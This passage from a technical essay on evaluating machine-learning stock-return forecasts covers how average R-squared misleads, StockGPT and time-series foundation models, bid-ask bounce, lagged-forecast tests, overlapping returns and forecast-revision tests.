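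### Why the square root fails

In a regression with one explanatory variable, R-squared is the square of the correlation. The average cross-sectional R-squared is therefore the average of the squared information coefficients. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, which gives

average R-squared = (mean information coefficient)² + variance of the information coefficient over dates

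The square root of the left-hand side equals the mean coefficient only if the coefficient is positive and the same on every date. Otherwise the square root is larger. In the earlier table of five stocks, the monthly R-squareds of 0.80, 0 and 0.50 correspond to correlations of 0.89, 0 and 0.71. The correlations average 0.53, but the square root of the average R-squared is 0.66.

Lewellen gives an extreme example in which beta fully explains returns each month but doesn't help predict them. Suppose each stock's return is its beta times the market's return, and the market is as likely to rise by 5 per cent as to fall by 5 per cent. When the market rises, the stocks with the highest betas earn the most, and the correlation between beta and return is 1. When it falls, they lose the most, and the correlation is −1. R-squared is therefore 1 every month. Yet the average slope is zero, because high-beta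 stocks lose as much in the bad months as they gain in the good ones. In the formula, the correlation has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.

Each date's R-squared comes from a line fitted after the returns are known. To profit from a fit that good, an investor would have to know the size and sign of the next day's slope in advance.

A pooled regression is much less likely to make an uninformative forecast look informative, because it fits one slope to all dates, so good and bad months offset each other. If each date's averages are subtracted and the dispersions are constant over time, the pooled R-squared is the square of the mean information coefficient. Lewellen found that pooled R-squareds were 20 to 50 times smaller than the average cross-sectional ones. For a single forecast, a gap of that size means the standard deviation of the information coefficient is between four and seven times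 its mean.

Other data show similar instability. The first three columns of numbers below are from Zhang and colleagues, who took them from earlier industry studies covering 1978–2009 (1997–2011 for the multi-factor model). The last two follow from the formula.

| Predictor | Number of stocks | Mean information coefficient | Standard deviation over dates | Average R-squared | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
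| Book-to-price ratio | 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.94% | 0.097 |
| Multi-factor model | 7,500 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.94% | 0.097 |
| Cash flow to price | 3,000 | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.89% | 0.094 |
| Past-year return | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.190 | 3.71% | 0.193 |

The book-to-price ratio and the multi-factor model have the same average R-squared, but the model's mean coefficient is nearly four times higher. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would take 10 periods of data to show that the mean coefficient is above zero for the model, and 173 for the book-to-price ratio. Cash flow to price and past-year return have the same mean coefficient, but the less reliable predictor of the two has four times the R-squared.

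Mai reports an adjusted R-squared, which subtracts the fit expected by chance if the stocks were independent. With 3,000 to 4,000 stocks, this lowers the R-squared by only about 0.03 percentage points. The adjustment doesn't remove the fit that arises because similar stocks move together. Stocks with high book-to-price ratios, for example, tend to do well or badly together, so returns across thousands of stocks can be positively related to the ratio one month and negatively related the next. This accounts for most of the variance in the book-to-price coefficient, which had a standard deviation of 0.096, compared with the 0.018 expected by chance if stocks were independent.

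### A forecast that predicts nothing and keeps its R-squared

Trading hundreds of stocks every day is expensive, so Mai trained a second network with the same design to forecast returns over the next 20 trading days (about a month). At the end of each month from 2001 to 2023, Mai compared the network's forecasts with the next month's returns, and then with the returns of the month after that.

| Forecast compared with | Average slope | t-statistic | Average R-squared | Square root of R-squared |
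|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next month's returns | 3.01 | 2.49 | 0.55% | 7.4% |
| The returns of the month after | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.43% | 6.6% |

When a month is skipped, the slope is almost zero, but nearly four fifths of the R-squared remains. Mai converts the R-squared without the skip into a correlation of 7.4 per cent, then writes that the correlation "shrinks to zero" when a month is skipped. The slope supports that conclusion, but converting the second R-squared in the same way gives a correlation of 6.6 per cent.

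A likely reason is that forecasts built from past returns sort stocks into groups that move together. If the stocks with high forecasts are mostly volatile ones, they will rise most in a good month and fall most in a bad one, whether or not the forecasts have any value. In the daily test, a one-day delay also cuts the slope by more than four fifths, from 0.50 to 0.09, but the R-squared by only about two thirds, from 1.19 to 0.41 per cent.

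### Estimating the daily correlation

Mai does not report the mean of the daily correlations, so the result below is an estimate based on the slope, the t-statistic and the R-squared.

Assume that the ratio of forecast dispersion to return dispersion is the same every day. Each day's correlation is then the day's slope times a constant, so the correlation and the slope vary by the same amount relative to their means. That amount follows from the t-statistic. Leaving aside any correlation between the slopes of different days, the t-statistic is the mean slope divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of days. There were about 5,800 trading days, so

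standard deviation ÷ mean = √5,800 ÷ 25.18 = 3.02

The variance of the correlation is therefore 3.02², or 9.1, times the square of its mean. Putting this into the formula for the average R-squared gives

0.0119 = (1 + 9.1) × (mean correlation)²

and the mean correlation is 0.034, or 3.4 per cent. About nine tenths of the R-squared comes from variation between days.

The first assumption probably does not matter much. If the ratio of dispersions varied independently of the slope, with a standard deviation of half its mean, the estimate would fall to about 3.1 per cent. The Newey-West correction in Mai's t-statistic matters more. If StockGPT did well in some periods and badly in others, the correction raised the standard error, and the slopes varied less than the calculation assumes. If it raised the standard error by half, the slopes' standard deviation would be 2.0 times their mean instead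 of 3.0, and the mean correlation would be 4.9 per cent. A range of 3 to 5 per cent is reasonable for the mean correlation.

StockGPT's profits provide a rough check. Zhang and colleagues show that, with normal distributions, the top fifth of stocks beats the bottom fifth by 2.8 times the information coefficient (the correlation between forecasts and returns) times the standard deviation of returns. For tenths, the multiplier is about 3.5. A long-short portfolio that used every stock earned 230 per cent a year before costs, or 0.91 per cent a day. In Mai's training data, 98 per cent of daily returns lay between −9.6 and 11.1 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 per cent under a normal distribution. With the multiplier for tenths, these figures give a correlation of nearly 6 per cent. I would not put much weight on this, because stock returns are not normal and the training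 data come from an earlier period. But it suggests that the true figure is nearer the top of the range than the bottom. A correlation of 11 per cent would require a standard deviation of only 2.4 per cent.

A mean correlation of 3 to 5 per cent is still very good for a forecast made only from past returns. It is perhaps twice the 2 per cent that Mai cites for forecasts from news, if that figure is an average of correlations, as Mai's wording suggests. Halving StockGPT's forecasts would have reduced squared error by roughly the square of the mean correlation, or 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, not 1.19 per cent.

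Applying the same steps to the 275 monthly regressions gives a mean correlation of about 1.1 per cent for the next month, compared with the 7.4 per cent in the table. The average monthly R-squared is about 45 times the square of the mean correlation, which is within the range Lewellen found.

### A slope of three, but in which units?

The monthly slope of 3.01 is hard to interpret because the forecasts and the realised returns may be in different units. Mai trained the monthly network to predict the mean daily return over the next 20 days. A stock that earns an average of 0.1 per cent a day gains about 2 per cent over the month, so if the forecasts stayed in daily units while the realised returns were monthly, a calibrated forecast would have a slope of about 20. A slope of 3.01 would then mean that the forecasts were too spread out. If the units matched, it would mean that the forecasts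 were far too close together and that investors should have tripled them.

Mai calls the forecasts "20-day return forecasts" but does not say whether they were multiplied by 20 before the regression. The two possibilities lead to quite different conclusions.

| | If the forecasts are monthly returns | If the forecasts are mean daily returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a calibrated forecast | 1 | about 20 |
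| Slope in matching units | 3.01 | 0.15 |
| Standard error in matching units | 1.21 | 0.06 |
| What the forecasts need | perhaps some stretching | shrinking by about 85 per cent |

In the first case, the slope is 1.7 standard errors above one, so the forecasts might be calibrated. In the second, the slope is far below 0.5, and the forecasts are much worse than the null forecast once converted to monthly returns.

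The portfolio returns slightly favour the second reading. Mai's monthly long-short portfolio earned about 13.5 per cent a year, or 1.1 per cent a month. If the slope of 3.01 holds at the extremes, the average forecasts of the top and bottom tenths differed by about 0.37 per cent. That gap is very small for a monthly forecast, compared with 3.09 per cent in Lewellen's forecasts. If it is a daily average, it comes to about 7.5 per cent a month, which is too large, but the daily network's forecasts were also too spread out. The returns don't settle the matter, but the dispersion of the forecasts would if it were published with its units.

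Nothing else in the monthly results depends on the answer. A researcher who mixes up daily and monthly returns, or percentages and decimals, can therefore easily miss the error, because only the slope will look odd.

### Returns of 119 and 27 per cent

Mai's main long-short portfolio leaves out the smallest 10 per cent of companies, then buys the stocks in the top tenth of each day's forecasts and shorts those in the bottom tenth. From 2001 to 2023 it earned 119 per cent a year with the same amount in every stock, and 27 per cent with amounts in proportion to companies' market values. The Sharpe ratios (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) were 6.5 and 1.0 respectively.

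The equally weighted return before trading costs was 230 per cent with every stock included, and 50 per cent without the smallest 30 per cent of companies. Mai considers this gap unsurprising, because small companies are more likely to be mispriced.

Mai allows for trading costs by assuming that the portfolio replaces all its stocks every day and that each trade costs 0.05 per cent. This takes about 50 percentage points a year off the return, which leaves the equally weighted portfolio with 69 per cent. Mai does not repeat the calculation for the value-weighted portfolio, but the same assumptions would turn its 27 per cent gain into a 23 per cent loss, and it would break even at a cost of 0.027 per cent per trade. Actual turnover is probably lower than this worst case. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tests another daily stock-ranking model, whose portfolio replaced 24 per cent of its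 holdings a day on average and broke even at a cost of 0.074 per cent.

A high information coefficient does not guarantee the best portfolio either. The coefficient depends on the whole cross-section, while a long-short portfolio holds only the stocks with the highest and lowest forecasts. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, the model with the lowest coefficient had the highest Sharpe ratio. A forecast that sorts the middle 80 per cent of stocks well and the rest badly would have a good coefficient but produce a poor portfolio, so the paper also reports the average return of each tenth of stocks.

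### Newer transformers

StockGPT learned from stock returns alone. Most of the newer models are time-series foundation models, which companies such as Amazon and Google train on large collections of data from many fields, hoping they can forecast any series. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested several on daily American stock returns over the same years as StockGPT. They used Amazon's Chronos as released, after further training on stock returns (fine-tuning), and trained from scratch on returns only. They compared these with CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

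Rahimikia and colleagues exclude shares priced below $5, so the table gives StockGPT's results with that filter too. They define a long-short return as half the difference in return between the top and bottom tenths, so their returns are doubled here to match Mai's. Each of their models took the previous 512 days of returns as input. All returns are before costs.

| Forecast | Equally weighted return per year | Sharpe ratio | Value-weighted return per year | Sharpe ratio |
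|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockGPT | 74% | 4.7 | 19% | 0.8 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on returns | 74% | 5.4 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Chronos, as released | 40% | 2.9 | 7% | 0.3 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −2% | −0.3 | −2% | −0.2 |
| CatBoost | 94% | 6.4 | 7% | 0.3 |

Chronos did only slightly better than StockGPT when trained on the same kind of data, though the samples are not quite identical. This is striking because that version of Chronos has about 46 million parameters, some fifty times as many as StockGPT, and Rahimikia and colleagues retrained it every year. CatBoost beat both when every stock counted equally, but most of its advantage came from smaller companies.

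Given only five days of past returns, Chronos as released lost about 61 per cent a year on the doubled scale. Rahimikia and colleagues describe such rankings as informative but inverted. The model predicts that recent movements will continue, but daily returns tend to reverse. An average cross-sectional R-squared would make these forecasts look good because squaring a correlation removes its sign, whereas the mean information coefficient would be negative.

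Toto, another model used as released, shows that forecasts can rank returns well while being far from them in size. Its Sharpe ratio was 6.1, close to CatBoost's, but its out-of-sample R-squared against a forecast of zero was −110.78 per cent, so its squared error was more than twice that of the zero forecast. With any realistic predictive slope, an error that large means the forecasts either varied about as much as the returns themselves or were far off on average. Conversely, when Chronos was given 252 days of returns, fine-tuning improved its out-of-sample R-squared from −2.49 to −1.85 per cent, but its yearly return on the doubled scale fell from 20 per cent to almost nothing.

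A few models did better with more data. A small version of Google's TimesFM reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.6 after Rahimikia and colleagues trained it on stock returns from around the world and on company characteristics. This was the best result among many combinations, so some of it is probably luck.

Other recent results are also mixed. *Kronos* (2025), which introduces a foundation model for financial markets, reports average information coefficients of 0.067 to 0.070 for its three model sizes across several markets, including Shanghai, India and cryptocurrencies. The best of the time-series models trained specifically for the task averaged 0.044, although one of them beat Kronos in Shanghai. These coefficients are higher than the estimate for StockGPT, but they come from different markets, so the comparison is loose. *From Index to Equity* (2026) trained a transformer on a stock index before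 fine-tuning it on individual stocks, and found that XGBoost, a decision-tree method like CatBoost, was better overall at predicting whether a stock would rise or fall. A transformer without the index training had the highest accuracy, but only because it predicted the same direction nearly every time.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compares foundation models with networks trained from scratch, using five large American stocks. The foundation models did better in eight of ten comparisons, but only two models were significantly better than a forecast of zero, each on a single stock. With five stocks, the study tests forecasts through time and provides little evidence about how well the models would rank stocks across a whole market.

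Researchers still differ in how they average. *AlphaPROBE* (2026), which searches for formulas that predict returns, averages the daily correlations before taking the absolute value, so good and bad days can offset each other. *AQuA* (2026), which describes AI agents that design trading models, calculates a correlation through time for each stock and defines R-squared as the average of the squared correlations. These correlations vary across stocks instead of dates, but the arithmetic is the same. If they average 0.04 and have a standard deviation of 0.04, the R-squared is twice the square of the mean.

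Trading costs remain the main obstacle for all the daily portfolios. Rahimikia and colleagues found that a few models stayed profitable at an assumed cost of 0.20 per cent, but every model they tested for costs lost money at 0.40 per cent.

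## The same forecasts used late: lagged and longer-horizon tests

A lagged-forecast test regresses a later period's return on a forecast made for an earlier period. It shows how quickly a forecast goes out of date, which matters to any investor who cannot trade at once. When Mai tested StockGPT's monthly forecasts with a one-month lag, the slope fell to zero.

Two other tests look similar. Suppose that at the end of January a forecaster publishes a forecast of each stock's return in February.

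- A lagged-forecast test compares the January forecasts with the returns of March.
- A longer-horizon test compares them with the total return from February to the following January.
- A comparison of two forecasts of the same outcome needs a forecast of March's return from January and another forecast of March's return from February.

The ideal slope depends on which month the forecast was made for. If a stock's expected advantage fades by a tenth each month, a perfect forecast for February has a slope of 0.9 when tested on March returns. This doesn't make the forecast flawed, since it was meant for February. A forecast made in January for March should allow for the fading, and so should have a slope of one.

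### StockGPT one day late

Mai also tested the daily version of StockGPT with a delay, using each forecast for the day after the one it was meant for.

| | Next day | One day late |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive slope (t-statistic) | 0.50 (25.18) | 0.09 (10.20) |
| Equally weighted portfolio, return per year | 119.1% (13.6) | 26.1% (7.6) |
| The same, without shares below $5 | 73.8% (13.6) | 19.5% (6.7) |
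| Value-weighted portfolio, return per year | 27.0% (4.3) | 5.8% (1.2) |

The slope and the returns all fall by roughly three quarters or four fifths. The slope falls by 0.41, which is at least fourteen standard errors whatever the correlation between the two estimates, and so far too large to be chance. After a day, the return on the equally weighted portfolio is still clearly above zero. The true return on the value-weighted portfolio could be anything from about −4 to +15 per cent a year, so we can conclude little about large companies from this test.

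All these returns are before trading costs. Under Mai's worst-case assumption about costs, the late portfolio would lose about 24 per cent a year.

The delay also fixes a timing problem in the main test, where StockGPT's forecast uses the closing price and Mai's portfolio trades at that same price. A real investor would have to estimate the close a few minutes early or trade a little after it. Waiting a full day is a strict correction, because the forecast may still have been useful in the first hour of the next morning.

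The fall has at least three possible explanations. StockGPT may detect information that other investors act on within a day. It may exploit short-term reversal, the tendency of stocks to reverse their recent price moves. Or it may predict movements in recorded prices that are unrelated to value.

Mai's evidence on reversal comes from regressing the portfolio's daily returns on those of three known strategies that use past prices, one of which buys last month's losers and sells last month's winners. The equally weighted portfolio tended to gain on the same days as this reversal strategy, and the three strategies together explained 26 per cent of its daily variation. But they left unexplained 112 of the 119 percentage points of its average return, and 19 of the 27 points for the value-weighted portfolio. This rules out monthly reversal as the main source of profit, but not a faster reversal,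 because a strategy that sorts stocks on a whole month of returns gives yesterday's return little weight.

### A predictable return that nobody can earn

At any moment a share has two prices. The bid is the most anyone is offering to pay, and the ask is the least anyone will accept. A seller who trades immediately gets the bid and a buyer who trades immediately pays the ask, so the recorded price can move between them even when the value of the share stays the same.

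Suppose a share is worth $10.00 every day, with a bid of $9.90 and an ask of $10.10. The closing price is the price of the day's last trade, which is equally likely to be at the bid or the ask.

| Monday's close | Tuesday's close | Return | Average return after this Monday close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid, $9.90 | Bid, $9.90 | 0 | +1.01% |
| Bid, $9.90 | Ask, $10.10 | +2.02% | +1.01% |
| Ask, $10.10 | Bid, $9.90 | −1.98% | −0.99% |
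| Ask, $10.10 | Ask, $10.10 | 0 | −0.99% |

Across many such shares, a forecaster can predict a return of +1.01 per cent for those that closed at the bid and −0.99 per cent for those that closed at the ask. These forecasts have a slope of exactly one and an R-squared of 50 per cent, about forty times StockGPT's. A long-short portfolio based on these forecasts gains 2 per cent a day on paper.

No ordinary trader can collect any of this. A trader who buys a share that closed at the bid pays the ask of $10.10 and gets only $9.90 when selling it the next day, a loss of 1.98 per cent. The trader could instead offer to buy at $9.90 and wait, as professional market makers do. But then the trade happens only if someone else chooses to sell at that price, and people are most eager to sell when bad news is coming.

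Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread in an Efficient Market*, used this bounce to measure the gap between bid and ask from closing prices alone:

spread = 2 × √(−covariance of successive price changes)

In the example the covariance is −0.01, and the formula recovers the $0.20 spread. The lecture notes *Trading costs* (2023) point out that the price cannot rise twice in a row when value is unchanged, which makes the covariance negative. After a rise, the price is at the ask, where it can only stay or fall.

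A delay of one day removes the bounce completely in this example. Monday's close has no bearing on whether Tuesday's last trade is at the bid, so Monday's forecast has a slope of zero for the return from Tuesday to Wednesday. In real data, a slope that survives a day's delay may still come from bounce, because sellers may be more impatient than buyers for several days running. *Intraday Patterns in the Cross-section of Stock Returns* (2010) raises this possibility when it discusses reversals at lags of up to five days. If a share that closes at the bid has a 59 per cent chance of closing there again the next day, instead of 50, then bounce alone produces a lagged slope that is 18 per cent of the next-day slope, the same ratio as StockGPT's.

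That match is only a warning. The size of the returns is a better guide to how much bounce might matter. The equally weighted portfolio gained about 0.47 per cent a day. If forecasts perfectly separated shares that had closed at the bid from those that had closed at the ask, a spread of 0.47 per cent would be enough to produce that gain. StockGPT uses only past returns and can't separate them nearly so well, so the spreads would have to be wider. Spreads that wide were common among small American companies in the early 2000s, so bounce could account for a good part of the result. It is a much less likely explanation for the value-weighted portfolio's gain of 0.11 per cent a day, because the largest companies' spreads are usually a few hundredths of a per cent.

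To find out, *Intraday Patterns in the Cross-section of Stock Returns* recalculates the returns separately from bids, asks, and the midpoints between them. Bounce cannot affect a return from bid to bid, but a large sale can if it temporarily pushes down both the bid and the ask. The recovery afterwards is a real reversal, which a trader can profit from if it is larger than the spread.

Another approach is to test the procedure that produces the forecasts. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, runs the whole procedure, from preparing the data to choosing the portfolio, on artificial prices. Some of these prices have unpredictable returns, so a significant result on them means that the procedure is faulty. Others add bid-ask bounce to an unpredictable value. A procedure that succeeds only on these prices has no statistical error, but it can show profits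 that do not exist.

### Lewellen's skipped month

Lewellen's forecasts use information that changes more slowly, and they weakened much less when used late. When he averaged payoffs over the previous ten years, the predictive slope was 0.77 for the next month and 0.76 when he skipped a month. When he averaged payoffs over only one year, skipping a month lowered the slope from 0.70 to 0.56.

This difference is expected, because the most recent month is one of 12 payoffs in a one-year average but only one of 120 in a ten-year average. The one-year forecasts seem to partly reflect a recent market tendency that is already weakening a month later. Skipping a month also gives bounce and short-term reversal time to disappear, so neither can explain the 0.76.

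The slopes of 0.77 and 0.76 shouldn't count as two separate successes, though. A company's book-to-market ratio and size hardly change in a month, and neither does a ten-year average, so the January forecasts are almost the same as the February forecasts. The lagged test therefore compares nearly the same numbers with nearly the same history of returns, and any luck in the original slope carries over to the lagged one.

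As an extreme example, someone who ranks technology companies first every month will have a positive slope over any period in which those companies did well. The forecasts never change, so the slope will be just as high with forecasts a month or a year old. All these results reflect the same fact, that technology companies did well.

Stable exposure to risk has the same effect. If investors earned a reward for bearing market risk, a forecast that merely ranks stocks by beta will have a positive slope at every lag over decades in which the market rose. That forecast is informative about returns, but it is not evidence that the forecaster found anything other investors had missed. Future information that leaks into the forecasts can also predict returns for as long as any legitimate signal, for example if it reveals which companies will prosper for years.

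Failing the test proves equally little on its own. An analyst who correctly predicts how share prices will react to tomorrow's earnings announcements will have a lagged slope near zero, because by the day after tomorrow the prices will have already moved and the forecasts will be too old to use. If investors overreact to the announcements, the lagged slope will even be negative.

Chance can also make a forecast look as if it has stopped working. The fall in StockGPT's monthly slope, from 3.01 to −0.08, has a t-statistic of just under 2 if the two slopes are uncorrelated, so the evidence that the monthly forecasts faded is about as weak as the evidence that they initially worked. A researcher can test the fall directly by subtracting one slope from the other on each date and applying the Fama-MacBeth procedure to the differences.

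### Old and new forecasts in one regression

The lagged test on its own cannot separate a forecast that contains lasting information from one that merely resembles its successor. A regression on both forecasts can:

return = a + b(new) × new forecast + b(old) × old forecast + residual

Let δ be the slope from regressing the new forecasts on the old ones, a measure of persistence. The slope in the ordinary lagged test is then

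lagged slope = b(old) + b(new) × δ

If the new forecast contains everything useful in the old one, b(old) is zero and the lagged slope is the ordinary slope times the persistence. The drop in Lewellen's slope from 0.77 to 0.76 would then require a persistence of 0.99, and the drop from 0.70 to 0.56 would require 0.80. StockGPT's daily forecasts would require a persistence of 0.18.

If a forecaster updates properly, b(old) should be zero, because any information in the old forecast was still available when the new one was made. The same applies to successive forecasts of one outcome. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) shows that when the outcome is regressed on all of them, the latest forecast should have a coefficient of one and every earlier forecast a coefficient of zero. Economists also use such regressions to compare rival forecasters.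 *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller) regresses actual changes in economic variables on forecasts from a survey of economists and from two commercial firms.

A positive b(old) usually means that the new forecast is noisy. Suppose that stocks' expected returns never change, and that each month's forecast is the expected return plus fresh noise whose variance equals that of expected returns across stocks. The new forecast has a slope of 0.5 on its own, and each forecast has a coefficient of one third when both are in the regression. The old forecast helps only because averaging the two cancels some of the noise. Together they account for two thirds of the variance of expected returns, up from half with the new forecast alone.

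A negative b(old) means a repeated forecast is worth less than a fresh one. This can happen if a forecaster recommends a stock, its price rises as predicted, and the forecaster keeps recommending it.

The method works badly when the old and new forecasts are highly correlated, which is when it would be most useful. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times as large as with one forecast alone. For forecasts as persistent as Lewellen's ten-year ones, even forty years of returns may not be enough to tell whether the old forecast adds information.

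### From one month to twelve

Persistence also determines what a monthly forecast implies about a longer period. Suppose a stock's forecast for next month is 1 percentage point above average, and the advantage shrinks to 0.9 of its size each month. The stock should then beat the average by 1 point in the first month, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third, and so on. Lewellen gives the formula for the total over h months, with persistence ρ:

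total advantage = monthly forecast × (1 − ρ^h) ÷ (1 − ρ)

With a persistence ρ of 0.9 and h = 12, the total is about 7.2 points rather than 12. For the same h, it is 2 points when ρ is 0.5 and 10.8 when ρ is 0.98.

So a calibrated monthly forecast should have a slope of about 7.2 in a regression of annual returns on it. An investor who multiplies the forecast by twelve to make it annual will find a slope of 0.6, and may wrongly conclude that the monthly forecast is exaggerated. The formula also shows why StockGPT's daily forecasts are of little use for monthly trading. If their slope keeps falling at the same rate as after the first day, a forecast 1 point above average is followed by an extra return of 0.50 points the next day, 0.09 the day after, and only about 0.61 in total, however long the investor holds the stock.

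R-squared usually rises with the horizon too, even though the forecasts are the same and contain no more information. In the example with a persistence of 0.9, the predictable part of the return becomes 7.2 times as large over a year, while the standard deviation of the unpredictable part grows only by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12. The correlation therefore roughly doubles, and R-squared rises about fourfold.

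### Years that overlap

Forty years of data (480 months) contain 469 twelve-month returns, but only 40 that don't overlap. Because the returns overlap, a single good month for the forecasts raises twelve annual slopes in a row.

Suppose the monthly slopes are independent and the forecasts hardly change. Annual slopes one month apart then have a correlation of 11/12, those two months apart 10/12, and so on down to zero. Adding up these correlations shows that the variance of the average slope is twelve times what the simple Fama-MacBeth formula gives. The standard error should therefore be 3.5 times as large, which reduces a t-statistic of 4 to 1.2.

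The Newey-West correction makes up most, but not all, of this difference because it gives less weight to longer gaps. With a maximum gap of 11 months, it multiplies the standard error by 2.8, which reduces the t-statistic from 4 to 1.4. With a maximum gap of 23 months, the t-statistic falls to 1.3. Patton and Timmermann note that even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors when they look more than one period ahead, so needing the correction is not a sign of a bad forecast. The correction is least reliable in short samples. Nikolopoulos warns that corrected t-statistics from a single year of daily returns still exceed the usual thresholds too often when there is no true effect.

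A neater solution uses the lagged test. Leaving compounding aside, an annual return is the sum of twelve monthly returns, so the annual slope is the sum of twelve monthly slopes, one for each month after the forecast. A researcher can regress each month's returns separately on the forecasts from one to twelve months earlier and add up the twelve slopes, which gives one sum per month. The average of these sums is practically the same as the average annual slope, and because no two sums use the same returns, the ordinary Fama-MacBeth standard error is about right.

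The sum also contains detail that an annual test hides. An annual slope of 3 could come from a gain of 0.25 in every month, or from a gain of 3 in the first month and nothing afterwards. An investor who needs several weeks to buy a large holding would want to know which. (In forecasts of a single series, such as the whole stock market, persistent predictors bring a further bias that these corrections do not remove.)

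### When forecasters change their minds

Economic forecasters often predict the same outcome several times, for example next year's growth in every month of this year, which allows a different test based on their revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast weakly efficient if the forecaster's past revisions do not predict later revisions or the final error. If a forecaster raises a forecast from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, and their increases are usually followed by further increases, the first increase should have been larger.

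Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated with earlier revisions, so these forecasters tended to incorporate news gradually.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare the revision with the error that follows:

outcome − new forecast = c + γ × (new forecast − old forecast) + residual

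If γ is 0.5, a forecast that rose by 1 point was still half a point too low on average, so the forecaster underreacted to the news. If γ is negative, the forecaster overreacted. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs that professional forecasters in the United States and other countries adjust slowly.

γ can be positive for an average of many forecasts even when every forecaster reasons well. Suppose news arrives that should raise forecasts by 1 point, and half the forecasters hear it this month and half next month. Everyone responds correctly to what they have heard. The average forecast rises by only 0.5 this month and is 0.5 too low, so γ is 1.

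Most stock forecasts cover only the next month, and nobody revises them. A researcher can construct a revision by using persistence to extend the old forecast. With a persistence of 0.9, a January forecast of 1 point above average for February implies 0.9 points above average for March. If the February forecast for March is 1.5 points above average, the revision is 0.6 points. The result then depends on having the right persistence as well as on the forecasts.

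### Limits that good forecasts must respect

Patton and Timmermann derive several further conditions from the fact that the best possible forecast's error is uncorrelated with the forecast itself. The variance of the outcome must then equal the variance of the forecast plus the mean squared error. Suppose that monthly returns have a variance of 100, and that the best forecast made just before the month has a variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 96. The best forecast of the same month made a year earlier uses less information, so its mean squared error must be at least 96 and its variance at most 4. If its mean squared error is 99, for example, its variance is 1.

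The early forecasts should therefore vary less than the late ones, which we can check before the outcomes are known. If forecasts made a year ahead have a variance of 6 and forecasts made a month ahead have a variance of 4, at least one set is wrong. The variance of the revisions can also be no more than twice their covariance with the outcome, since forecasters who learn little between two dates should not change their forecasts much.

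These checks can catch faults that a predictive slope cannot. If a forecaster adds noise to a good forecast and then shrinks it by the right amount, the slope returns to one but the forecasts vary too little. If this happens only to the late forecasts, they may vary less than the early ones. When Patton and Timmermann examined the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth and inflation, the new tests often detected problems that the usual slope tests missed. The new tests also miss some faults. For example, someone who halves every forecast at every horizon can pass the variance check despite having a slope of two.

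A check that uses no outcomes tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Patton and Timmermann point out that consistent forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one would pass.

The comparison must also hold the outcome fixed. American economic growth became much steadier around 1984, so a 1982 forecast of growth in 1983 could easily have a larger error than one for 1985, despite its shorter horizon. Comparing early and late forecasts of growth in 1985 avoids this problem.

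### Machine forecasts that overreact

Economists have often read failures of the revision test as evidence of human psychology. In *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, Frank, Gao and Yang (2023) applied the test to forecasts of American companies' earnings per share from 1986 to 2019 and found that algorithms fail it too. They compared human analysts with a random forest, with gradient boosting (decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of the last) and with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. All three use some form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting past data too closely.

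| | Human analysts | Ridge regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead: γ | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| One year ahead: squared error | 0.959 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| Two years ahead: γ | −0.003 | −0.606 | −0.233 | −0.237 |
| Two years ahead: squared error | 1.988 | 4.011 | 2.088 | 2.076 |

One year ahead, the analysts underreacted and the algorithms came closer to passing the test. Two years ahead, the analysts passed, but all three algorithms overreacted strongly. The algorithms' inputs included the analysts' average forecast, and therefore some human judgement, but the overreaction at two years could not have come from the analysts, who showed none at that horizon.

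Frank and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a forecaster sees a company's true earning power mixed with noise. If the noise is new each year, the model gives

γ = [(1 − ρ²) × λ − ρ² × N] ÷ [(1 − ρ²) × S + (1 + ρ²) × N]

where ρ is the persistence of earning power, S its variance, N the variance of the noise and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the forecaster respond too little to real changes, which raises γ. Noise makes the forecaster revise when nothing has changed, which lowers it. With ρ at 0.9 and both variances at 1, γ is −0.41 without a penalty and −0.31 with a penalty of 1. The model needs a penalty of more than 4 to bring γ to zero.

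Frank and colleagues go further than their model allows when they conclude that rational forecasters fail the test. The forecaster in the model uses only the latest noisy figure and ignores last year's, even though comparing the two would help to separate noise from a real change. A forecaster who combined all the past figures in the best way would have a γ of zero. Rejecting these forecasts is therefore correct, because they leave useful information unused, but the psychological explanation does not follow from the rejection.

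The accuracy figures are also evidence against calling the two-year forecasts optimal. Ridge regression's squared error was twice the analysts', and the other two algorithms were also slightly less accurate than the analysts. The size of the overreaction depended heavily on the set-up. With fewer predictors and default settings, ridge regression's γ was −0.190 instead of −0.606.

The experiments support the mechanism better than the claim of rationality. When Frank and colleagues strengthened the regularisation, γ rose, as the model predicts. It was lower for young companies and for those that spend heavily on research, whose accounts are probably a less reliable guide to their earning power. Frank and colleagues also looked up the education of 858 analysts and found that the 173 with technical degrees moved sharply towards overreaction after 2013, when free software had made these methods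 easy to use. The other analysts changed only a little. The link to machine learning is plausible but indirect, because the study did not observe which analysts used the software and included only those still forecasting in 2018.

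## Neural network forecasts of US stocks: out-of-sample R-squared

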